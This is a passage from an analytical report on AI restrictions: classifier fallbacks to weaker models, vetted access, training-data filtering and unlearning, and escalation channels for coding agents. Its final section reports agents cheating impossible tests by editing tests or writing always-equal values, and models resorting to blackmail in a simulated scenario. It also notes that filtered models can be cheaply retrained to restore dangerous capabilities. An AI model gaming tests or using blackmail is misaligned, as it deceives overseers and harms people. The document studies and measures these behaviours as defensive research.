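Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and give more help to doctors and nurses. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

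The size of this reduction shows how broad the first version was. If the mix of requests in the tests stayed the same, at least 85% of the original biology fallbacks were for questions that Anthropic let Fable answer two months later.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a similar change in cybersecurity. It told users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of this reduction, which Anthropic presents as a drop in false positives, came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which the older safeguards treated as too ambiguous to allow. It is still not allowed to write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or to carry out penetration tests, which are authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses.

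The stricter June classifier targeted much the same kind of vulnerability search that Fable 5.1 now allows. Anthropic says it allows this search because defenders need to find flaws to fix them. Anthropic had also shown in June that weaker models could do some of this work, so the restriction protected very little.

Anthropic says in its technical report on Fable 5.1 that, even after these changes, it kept a wider safety margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The report counts a blocked request as a false positive only if Anthropic did not intend the classifier to block that use. So when a legitimate drug designer's request is passed to the weaker model, it is not a false positive, because Anthropic means to block the topic. Anthropic can therefore report fewer false positives while such professionals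 see no improvement.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026 with the same basic arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Prices fell by a fifth, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic still warns that people who use Fable for routine security work should expect frequent fallbacks.

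### Users who can manage with Opus

The weaker model is probably an adequate substitute for ordinary questions. Opus 5 scored 70.0% on CursorBench, a programming test, against 70.5% for the original Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Opus 5 scored 56.6% without tools and Fable 5 scored 57.8%. A patient who asks what a blood test means probably wouldn't notice the difference, and since August most such patients have received Fable's answer.

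Programmers may lose slightly more. The first two rows of the table compare Fable with Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards. The last three compare Mythos with Opus 5.5 on specialist work, with Opus's safeguards switched off. The last column is the lower score divided by the higher. The figures come from *Made with Fable 5.1* and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Test | Mythos | Alternative | Share of Mythos's score |
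|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 60.9% | Fable 5.1: 55.8% | 92% |
| Scientific computing tasks | 75.3% | Fable 5.2: 74.6% | 99% |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 76.3% | Opus 5.5: 67.6% | 89% |
| Finding known software flaws again | 89.6% | Opus 5.5: 81.3% | 91% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | Opus 5.5: 82.6% | 97% |

The first two rows suggest that Fable's safeguards leave most technical users with over 90% of the original performance, about the level the LessWrong commenter had in mind. But test scores are only a proxy for value. If one blocked step stops a whole project, the user loses far more than the scores suggest.

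The last three rows are too optimistic for security researchers and biologists. A flagged request to Fable goes to the older Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, not to an unrestricted Opus 5.5, and those older models have their own safeguards that may block it again. The gap can also be larger on open-ended research. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

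Anthropic cannot close this gap simply by choosing a better fallback model. Opus 5.5 is so strong in biology that the company gave it classifiers similar to Fable's, and dual-use biology requests to it now fall back to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A fallback model good enough for a professional virologist would probably also be good enough for a weapons developer who wrote like one, since both want the same capability and a system that looks only at the request can't distinguish them.

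### Access for people whom the developer has checked

With vetted access, the developer avoids this problem by checking a person's or organisation's identity and purpose, then relaxing some safeguards for their account. Restricted requests from everyone else still go to the weaker model.

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave a few organisations that defend important software access to an early model called Mythos Preview. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said further expansions would prioritise providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. When Mythos 5 launched, members could upgrade to it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

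Security teams can apply for a second route, the Cyber Verification Program. At first it relaxed the safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that from 6 October the programme had three levels of access, including access to Mythos 5.1, and that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. Approval depends on the stated purpose. In an acceptance email to one applicant, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic said it had adjusted the account's safeguards to allow the cyber uses described in the application.

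Some defenders can benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that Enterprise customers can run Claude Security on the model to scan their own code and get suggested fixes. For a company that only wants to repair its software, this may be a better near-substitute than Opus because it provides Mythos's results, though only for a permitted task. Claude Security is less useful to a researcher who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

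Access for biology researchers came more slowly. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join a programme in the coming weeks. By 27 August, it had enrolled its first participants through a scheme developed with the US government, while other biology and chemistry researchers remained limited to Opus models. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Mythos for their own research and development, with safeguards adapted to professional biology. The other safeguards still apply, so a drug company's approval doesn't give it access to help with cyberattacks.

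OpenAI has comparable schemes, including its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. When choosing them, OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls, among other things. It admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set out a framework for managed access to biological AI tools, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

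These programmes leave out many people with legitimate needs. A student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory may have no institution that can sign an agreement or show its security controls. Access also depends on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 launched, only a set of American organisations could use it, and Anthropic had to coordinate with the US government before it could admit others. According to SecurityWeek, organisations that wanted Mythos through Glasswing had to meet strict security requirements, with a focus on critical infrastructure. A small hospital might need the help more than a large bank but find it harder to qualify.

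Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the related concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A firm that a developer turns down may be at a disadvantage against both attackers and approved competitors. The developer also has a commercial interest in approving large customers, though this alone does not show that its decisions are biased.

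Vetted access could make a restriction last longer by winning over its most knowledgeable opponents. A security company with access to Mythos has less reason to campaign against Fable's classifiers or to look for ways round them. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how many applicants it rejects, how long approval takes, or what rejected applicants do next. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the programmes satisfy most specialists or only a small, well-connected group.

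### Which restrictions stayed in place

Several restrictions from Fable's first six months can be compared because they all applied to closely related models from the same company. The table shows what happened to each, including the one the government imposed.

| What the restriction covered | What users got instead | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday biology and medicine | Opus 4.8, then Opus 5 | Mostly dropped in August |
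| Professional biology | Opus, or Mythos for a vetted few | Still in force |
| Searching source code for vulnerabilities | Opus 4.8 | Tightened in June, allowed from Fable 5.1 |
| Writing exploits and penetration testing | Opus 4.8, or vetted access | Still in force |
| Work on frontier language models | A secretly weakened answer, then visible fallback | Still in force, later added to Opus 5.5 |
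| Extracting the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 at launch, later nothing | Still in force and stricter |
| All use of Fable (government order) | Anthropic's other models | Lifted after 18 days |

On a simple reading, this is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Anthropic largely dropped the restriction on everyday biology, where Opus came closest to replacing Fable, but kept the restrictions affecting professional biologists and penetration testers, for whom Opus was a much poorer replacement. The company seems to have kept the blocks that prevented the most serious harm and removed those that inconvenienced many people for little gain in safety.

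The restriction on extracting a model's reasoning is the clearest case of one that offers no substitute. At launch, Anthropic passed requests that looked like distillation to Opus 4.8. It later began to block attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped new API accounts from using another common technique. Few ordinary users need a transcript of the model's private reasoning, so most had little temptation to extract it. The companies that do want it may want it badly, but Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to stop them because they could use it to build competing products.

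The reasons for the changes also differ. False positives led to the August update on biology. The June reversal was a response to secrecy, since Anthropic kept the restriction on frontier development and changed only how it treated users. Lost value seems to have mattered most for vulnerability searches, which defenders needed and could already do with other models. Users or customers had complained in each case, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash over the rerouting at launch. But complaints alone do not explain the outcomes, because most professional biologists still get Opus even though they had at least as much reason to complain as patients did.

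The fallback may still have helped overall. Most people could use Fable for most things, so Anthropic could keep some strict limits without giving up its main market. If Fable had refused every flagged request, Anthropic might have lost more customers and had to loosen its classifiers sooner. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning users to a fallback or a plain refusal. Users can turn automatic switching off, which allows a similar comparison, but those who do probably differ from those who don't.

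Falling back to a weaker model also has limits as a way to keep releasing stronger ones. Each new generation widens the gap between the best model and one that is safe to offer in its place, unless the safer model also improves. Anthropic's Opus models have improved, but Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are now capable enough that the company has given them fallbacks too.

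## Removing dangerous capabilities while keeping the rest

Anthropic's classifiers leave the dangerous knowledge inside Fable, so a new jailbreak might expose it. Developers can instead try to build a model without that knowledge. This approach matters most for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own machine can switch off any classifier. If the removal is precise enough, the altered model is the near-substitute for the full model, and most users never notice that anything is missing.

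Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data, while unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses particular knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology that might help someone make a weapon. It works in four steps:

1. A language model draws up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
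2. A program searches all the training data for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates whether each contains dangerous knowledge or only ordinary biology.
4. The researchers discard the documents that score above a threshold, replace them with harmless ones, and train a new model from scratch.

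The researchers used the classifier only in the final phase of training one model. For a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document containing two or more of the terms. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The threshold determines how much useful material the filter removes along with the dangerous material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe similar work at Anthropic to filter out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When they set the threshold too strictly, the model mainly lost knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents did not improve the filter. When they added it as a second check, the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly.

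In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about farming contains one sentence about a disease, their method hides that sentence from the model and keeps the rest. This did less damage to neighbouring subjects than document filtering did for the same reduction in the unwanted ability.

### Measuring what the model has lost

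Researchers usually measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless but close to what a weapons developer would need to know. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions scores 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others.

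Any general ability a model loses because of the restriction is a form of alignment tax. O'Brien and colleagues measured this loss by testing general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They tested school and college biology separately, since the restriction is most likely to reduce performance in harmless biology.

Their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on the harder version of the weapons test, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology. But the researchers had trained the models only far enough for 50% accuracy on the public test, so even the unfiltered model had limited dangerous knowledge.

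Anthropic's result was weaker. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data had been through the filter, and calculated the share of dangerous knowledge that survived as

share kept = (accuracy with filter − 25%) / (accuracy without filter − 25%)

Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the filtered model kept 5.8 of the original 8.7 points above chance, or about two-thirds. It showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. A filter can therefore leave most of the capability it was meant to remove, even with almost no loss to honest users.

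Filtering training data may remove more of a targeted skill from larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to have dangerous skills, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep biology. At the largest size, filtering out individual tokens left the model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering out whole documents left it only as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exam questions. It did slightly worse on biology than an unfiltered model, but no worse on other subjects.

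The medical restriction barely lowered the model's scores on general tests, yet a nurse would find the model useless. These tests cover only the abilities that the developer decided to keep, so a small drop in scores doesn't mean that few users will miss the ones it removed.

Real training data is also harder to sort than these experiments suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several difficulties: high costs, filtering errors, the many languages of the internet, and texts that are harmful only in some contexts.

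### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. One leading method, RMU, uses two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on harmless subjects. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the following quantity small:

‖a(F) − r‖² + α × ‖a(K) − a₀(K)‖²

Here a(F) denotes the model's internal activations on text to forget, and r is a fixed random vector. The first term shrinks as the activations on dangerous text become meaningless. In the second term, a₀(K) and a(K) are the activations on harmless text before and after the change, so this term shrinks when the model processes harmless text as it used to. The number α balances the two terms, and must be high enough to preserve the model's general ability but low enough to remove the dangerous knowledge.

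O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which pushes a model's activations on dangerous text to be at right angles to their original direction. It did about as well as filtering on the same tests and had a similarly small effect on general ability. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more, but filtering did better on the harder version. A developer who looked only at these scores would probably choose circuit breaking, because it doesn't require training a new model.

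### How well the removal survives retraining

Anyone with an open-weight model can train it further, and filtering's main advantage is that it withstands this better than other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. Circuit breaking weakened quickly even when the retraining had nothing to do with biology. Companies routinely adapt models to their own work, so they could remove this safeguard by accident. Rathi and Radford likewise found that restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU.

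But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by retraining the model with less than $100 of computing. Finding the data and having the skill may be larger obstacles than the cost. In the first section's inequality, filtering raises c enough to deter a casual user, but probably not someone who badly wants the capability.

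A filtered model can also use dangerous information included in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, but this often made it better at the weapons questions.

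Filtering can also affect what a model refuses. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions. The model with token filtering learned this well, but the one with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The way a developer removes a capability can therefore lead the model to refuse requests in subjects the developer meant to leave alone.

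There is little public evidence on how consistently developers filter for weapons knowledge. Several have mentioned it, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien also reported seeing little on the subject from open-source developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists filtering as part of the model's safety work, but mentions only sexual content and personal data. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer loosened such a filter from one model to the next.

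### A capability that can be switched off

Filtering gives everyone the same reduced model, including people with a good reason to want the full one. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but this would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get several versions from one training run.

The GRAM method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, training always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. Virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, and the developer can later switch it off. This would suit vetted access, since approved biologists could use the model with the module on.

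Roland and colleagues express the result as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to become equally good at the subject. A ratio of 1 means no loss. In a test on children's stories, with story topics in place of dangerous subjects, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On general material, GRAM scored 0.94 and the filtered models 0.96, so GRAM's loss was equivalent to about 6% of the training compute. GRAM still scored 0.61 on one topic it was meant to remove, presumably because children's stories have so much in common.

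They then trained larger models on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering, and withstood a limited amount of retraining better than unlearning did. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones lost more of the removed abilities but still lost little of the others. This is promising for companies that keep their models on their own servers. A developer that publishes its model would have to leave the sensitive modules out, and could not give them to approved users without risking a leak.

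### Biological models without human viruses

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA instead of text. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences. Its developers trained it without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. They were publishing the model openly and did not want it to spread the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

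The loss affected a small group. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that the exclusion weakened both Evo 2's modelling of human viruses and its predictions about them. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo 2 could identify mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape the immune system. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing would score 0.5. Evo 2 did no better than guessing, while a tool built for the task scored 0.8.

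Virologists with this question therefore lost little, because they already had a better tool, but others may have lost more. Black and colleagues warn that limiting such models could slow vaccine design, which would matter most in a pandemic. Researchers could still use AI for some work on viruses. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Arc Institute scientists had used it to create new viruses.

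Nobody knows exactly how much ability Evo 2 lost from the exclusion, because there is no unfiltered version for comparison. To make such a comparison, Maiwald and colleagues trained their own protein models with and without viral proteins. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in those proteins by 0.124. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

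Most of the loss in these averages came from one viral family, the retroviruses, while some other families showed almost no loss. A safeguard can therefore look effective on average but do little against a particular pathogen.

Maiwald and colleagues also compared broad and narrow filters. For a model with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter removed only human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the data. The broad filter removed all viruses and similar proteins, which made up 4.8%. That was about 42 times as much data, but it increased the effect on viral proteins by a factor of only 1.6. The narrow filter also left the model's knowledge of other viruses largely intact. A developer could therefore keep a model useful to many virologists by excluding less data, although the advantage of broad filters grew with model size.

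Others have partly restored what Evo 2's developers left out. Black and colleagues retrained the model, which then scored 0.59 on the immune-escape test, still far below the specialised tool. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also tested Evo 2, and Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* concludes from that work that the exclusion was cheap to reverse and had never removed all the knowledge. In Maiwald and colleagues' own models, restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 of computing, even at the largest size. The team suggests controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

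All of these restorations were safety tests, and there is no count of how many other people have done the same. The developers have kept the restriction, which was in place when they first described Evo 2 in February 2025 and, as Progress Educational Trust reports, when the study appeared in Nature. It may have lasted because most biologists kept everything they needed, as the near-substitute claim would suggest. An equally good explanation is that few users wanted human viruses in the model and the developers had little to gain by adding them.

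### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Filtering removed something many users did want from Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The company released the first version with open weights in August 2022, after training it on loosely filtered images from the web, including pornography. People soon used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

For version 2.0, released that November, the company filtered sexual images out of the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the founder, Emad Mostaque, telling users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". A model that had learned both could combine them. Critics accused the company of censorship, and one group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that users could retrain the model on sexual images, so the company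 did not expect the removal to be permanent.

The filter also removed much more than pornography. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder to generate people of any kind. Within weeks of the release, the company issued version 2.1 with a less strict filter that still excluded adult content but produced fewer false positives. Anthropic later changed its biology classifier in a similar way, keeping the main restriction but blocking less of the material around it.

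Users also complained that version 2.0 could no longer reliably imitate particular artists or depict celebrities. Mostaque attributed this to a new component that interpreted prompts, not to filtering (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*). So some people who rejected version 2.0 may not have cared about sexual content.

### Which version people kept using

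In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the modified versions of each model on Civitai, a site where users share them. The first column of numbers in the table shows their counts, and the other two are calculated from those counts and the ratios they report. SDXL is a model that Stability AI released in July 2023.

| Base model | Variants tagged as sexual | Other variants (approx.) | Share tagged as sexual |
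|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 76,000 | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 930 | 17% |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 28,000 | 41% |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds. Kamachee and colleagues present the drop in sexual variants as evidence that filtering reduces sexual use, but most of it arose because people on the site barely used version 2 for anything. The looser filter in version 2.1 evidently did not bring them back, since the count for 2.x includes that version.

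Civitai attracts people who want sexual images, and the number of variants doesn't measure the number of users, but other evidence points the same way. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, over two years after version 2.0 came out. According to a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), models based on version 1.5 remained the most popular means of generating child abuse imagery in dark-web communities.

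Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI went back to training on sexual images with SDXL after the backlash. They infer this from how people used the model, because the company did not describe how it had filtered the data. In December 2023, Stability AI said it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune (2023). Both could be true if the filter had become much weaker, but the public record doesn't settle the matter.

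### Rivals that a developer cannot withdraw

Evo 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 had similar safeguards, and people could undo both by retraining. The models differed in how many people wanted the missing capability and what alternatives those people had. Most Evo 2 users had no interest in human viruses, but demand for sexual images was so strong that their share of images on Civitai rose from 56% to 73% between October 2023 and April 2024, according to figures in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025).

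Many users of Stable Diffusion also had an unrestricted alternative from the start, because they had already downloaded version 1. Keeping it took no effort, so c was close to zero, and they would have had a reason not to upgrade even if version 2 had retained 99% of the value. Stability AI could have persuaded them to upgrade only by making the new model better for them overall. Version 2 drew better landscapes and buildings, but this was not enough for users who mainly wanted pictures of people.

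A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the old version for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew GPT-4o, but nobody can do this with a published model. In the article published by Fortune, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of the older Stable Diffusion, "We can't take that back", because so many people had it on their own machines. Removing copies from websites also has a limited effect. When Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people in May 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

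Kamachee and colleagues nevertheless argue that safeguards on new models can still be useful once an unrestricted one is in circulation. An old model can't do everything a new one can. The image generators of 2022 could not make convincing videos, so the developers of the first good open-weight video models had another chance to leave sexual content out.

Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from the training data for its video model Wan, though it gave few details. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the forum 4chan, found that Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos and that users can still adapt it to produce sexual content. With so much demand, a few people who restore a capability and share the result can supply everyone else.

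A capability that few people want is less likely to come back this way, so filters are more promising for biological models. But the number of people who restore a capability is a poor measure of the remaining danger. If 99.9% of users leave a filter on sexual images alone, a developer might consider it a success, but one capable person who restores the missing capability for a pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

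## Giving AI agents a permitted way out of an impossible task

Like the users and developers discussed so far, an AI agent (a model that works through a task by running commands and using other software) can break a restriction. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding code that passes a set of tests, and instruct them not to cheat, for example by editing the tests. The reward and the instruction conflict when no honest solution can pass. This may happen because a test contains a mistake or because the agent lacks permission to change the file that needs fixing.

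The near-substitute here is a permitted exit. Instead of carrying on, the agent may stop and explain why the task can't be done, or report the problem to an overseer through a tool called an escalation channel.

The comparison with users is loose, because a user who settles for a partial answer has decided it is good enough, while an agent follows tendencies it acquired in training. In the first section's inequality, V becomes the strength of the agent's tendency to make the tests pass. An exit raises s, and a rule against cheating raises c.

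How much value the exit retains depends on the developer's goals, not the agent's. The developer wants working software, so a pass obtained by cheating is worthless to it and may do harm by hiding a fault. The developer loses something by offering an exit only if agents take it on tasks they could have finished honestly.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a test that had required the answer 4 now required 5. In another, two tests required different answers to the same input. Agents could read and edit the tests, but had instructions not to modify them and to stop if they found a flawed one.

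GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49% of the time on 349 tasks with contradictory tests, drawn from real software projects. Some agents edited the tests, while others cheated more subtly. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a value that counted as equal to any text the test compared it with.

The researchers then let agents submit a set phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time. On the original, solvable tasks, agents did only slightly worse with the option.

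Using the flag also ended the run early, but this probably explains little of the drop in cheating. Normally, agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed, and repeated failure might push them towards cheating. Across all the models, however, allowing repeated attempts raised cheating only from 33% to 38%.

The wording of the rule also mattered. GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time when the instructions only forbade editing the tests, and 54% when they also told it to stop if a test was flawed. On simpler problems involving a single file, stricter wording cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. A rule alone was almost enough on the simple problems, but the exit made a much larger difference on the complicated ones.

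Zhong and colleagues also tested enforcement, the main rival explanation for why restrictions hold. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made agents worse at honest work. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss, but agents could still cheat without editing them.

### Separating the rule from the exit

Every agent in *ImpossibleBench* had a rule against cheating, so the results don't show what an exit does without that rule. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested the rule and the exit separately. "Reward hacking" is the usual term for getting a high score without doing the intended task.

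Gomez used nine programming problems with faulty automatic checkers. Most checkers accepted only one answer even though the problem allowed several, so an agent could solve the problem correctly and still fail. A run counted as cheating if the agent wrote the expected answers directly into its code or edited the test files.

Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions:

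- In the baseline, the agent had neither a policy nor an escalation channel.
- With the channel only, it could send a human reviewer a report on the problem, what it had tried and what the reviewer should look into.
- With the policy only, it had a document that defined reward hacking and listed forbidden acts, such as changing tests.
- With both, it had the document and the channel.
- With a brief rule, its instructions defined reward hacking and told it not to do it, but it had neither the document nor the channel.

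The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model cheated.

| Model | Baseline | Channel only | Policy only | Both | Brief rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.4 | 28.9 | 31.1 | 17.8 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.2 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6 | 17.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
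| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| All models | 23.6 | 15.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 16.9 |

The permitted way out alone cut cheating by about a third, the policy alone by more than half, and the two together by more than three-quarters. No condition included a penalty for cheating, so the policy worked more like a norm than an enforced rule.

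The channel and the policy seem to have worked largely independently. In Gomez's statistical model, the channel divided the odds of cheating by 2.1 and the policy divided them by 4.1. Together they divided the odds by 9.2, close to the figure of about 8.8 expected if the two effects simply multiplied. It is less certain that the policy had a larger effect than the channel, because their margins of error overlap (1.4 to 3.3 for the channel and 2.5 to 6.7 for the policy).

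The policy-only and channel-only conditions also don't cleanly separate the rule from the exit. The policy-only instructions told agents not to complete a task that conflicted with the policy, which gave them permission to stop. The channel-only instructions called reporting "always preferable to gaming the tests", which is close to a rule. The combined instructions required agents to report any conflict and added that doing so did not count as failing the task. Some of the combined effect may come from that wording.

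The results also depend on the strict definition of cheating, which counted an agent that edited a test even if it also solved the problem correctly. Agents did this in 30 of the 360 baseline runs, 16 with the channel, 18 with the policy and 6 with both. Without these runs, the cheating rates are about 15%, 11%, 5% and 4%. The four conditions rank in the same order, but adding the channel to the policy then lowers the rate by only about one percentage point.

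### Two models that resisted

With both the channel and the policy in place, only the two Gemini models still cheated. The other six models together cheated in 49 of 270 runs at baseline, 24 with the channel alone, 7 with the policy alone and none with both. A clear written policy was nearly enough to stop those six from cheating.

Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated slightly more often with either measure alone than with neither, and twice as often with the brief rule. It cheated least with both measures, but it never used the channel in that condition, so the act of reporting didn't cause the reduction. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each figure for a single model comes from only 45 runs.

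Gomez argues that the channel redirects agents from cheating to reporting, because only 2 of the 154 runs that included a report also involved cheating. Most runs involve no cheating, so we would expect a low number even if reporting and cheating were unrelated. But we would then expect about 14, so the result still supports the argument.

### What the developer keeps

Agents solved 50.6% of the problems at baseline and 52.5% with both measures, according to checkers that Gomez built to replace the faulty ones. This difference is within the margin of error, and the true effect could be a drop of about five points. The cost per run did not change detectably either, while runs with the brief rule cost 16.6% more than runs with both measures.

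Agents could also report a fault and still finish the job. With both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a report in 24 runs and submitted a correct solution in 10 of those runs.

Of the 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault in the checker. In runs where agents had the channel, monitoring their written reasoning and code comments revealed the fault 38.2% of the time, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. The reports may therefore be more useful to the developer than the dishonest passes they replace, because they accurately describe a broken test.

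The main limit on these results is that they all come from nine contest problems, with baseline cheating rates from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez also ran the full comparison only on models that cheated in at least 8% of baseline runs, excluding six that rarely or never cheated.

An earlier study by Gomez suggests that exits can work outside programming. Gomez gave ten models an escalation channel in a simulated scenario testing whether they would resort to blackmail, and the rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. The effect was much larger than on the programming problems, but the study did not separate the channel's effect from that of a written policy or a simple instruction.

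### Exits that agents ignore

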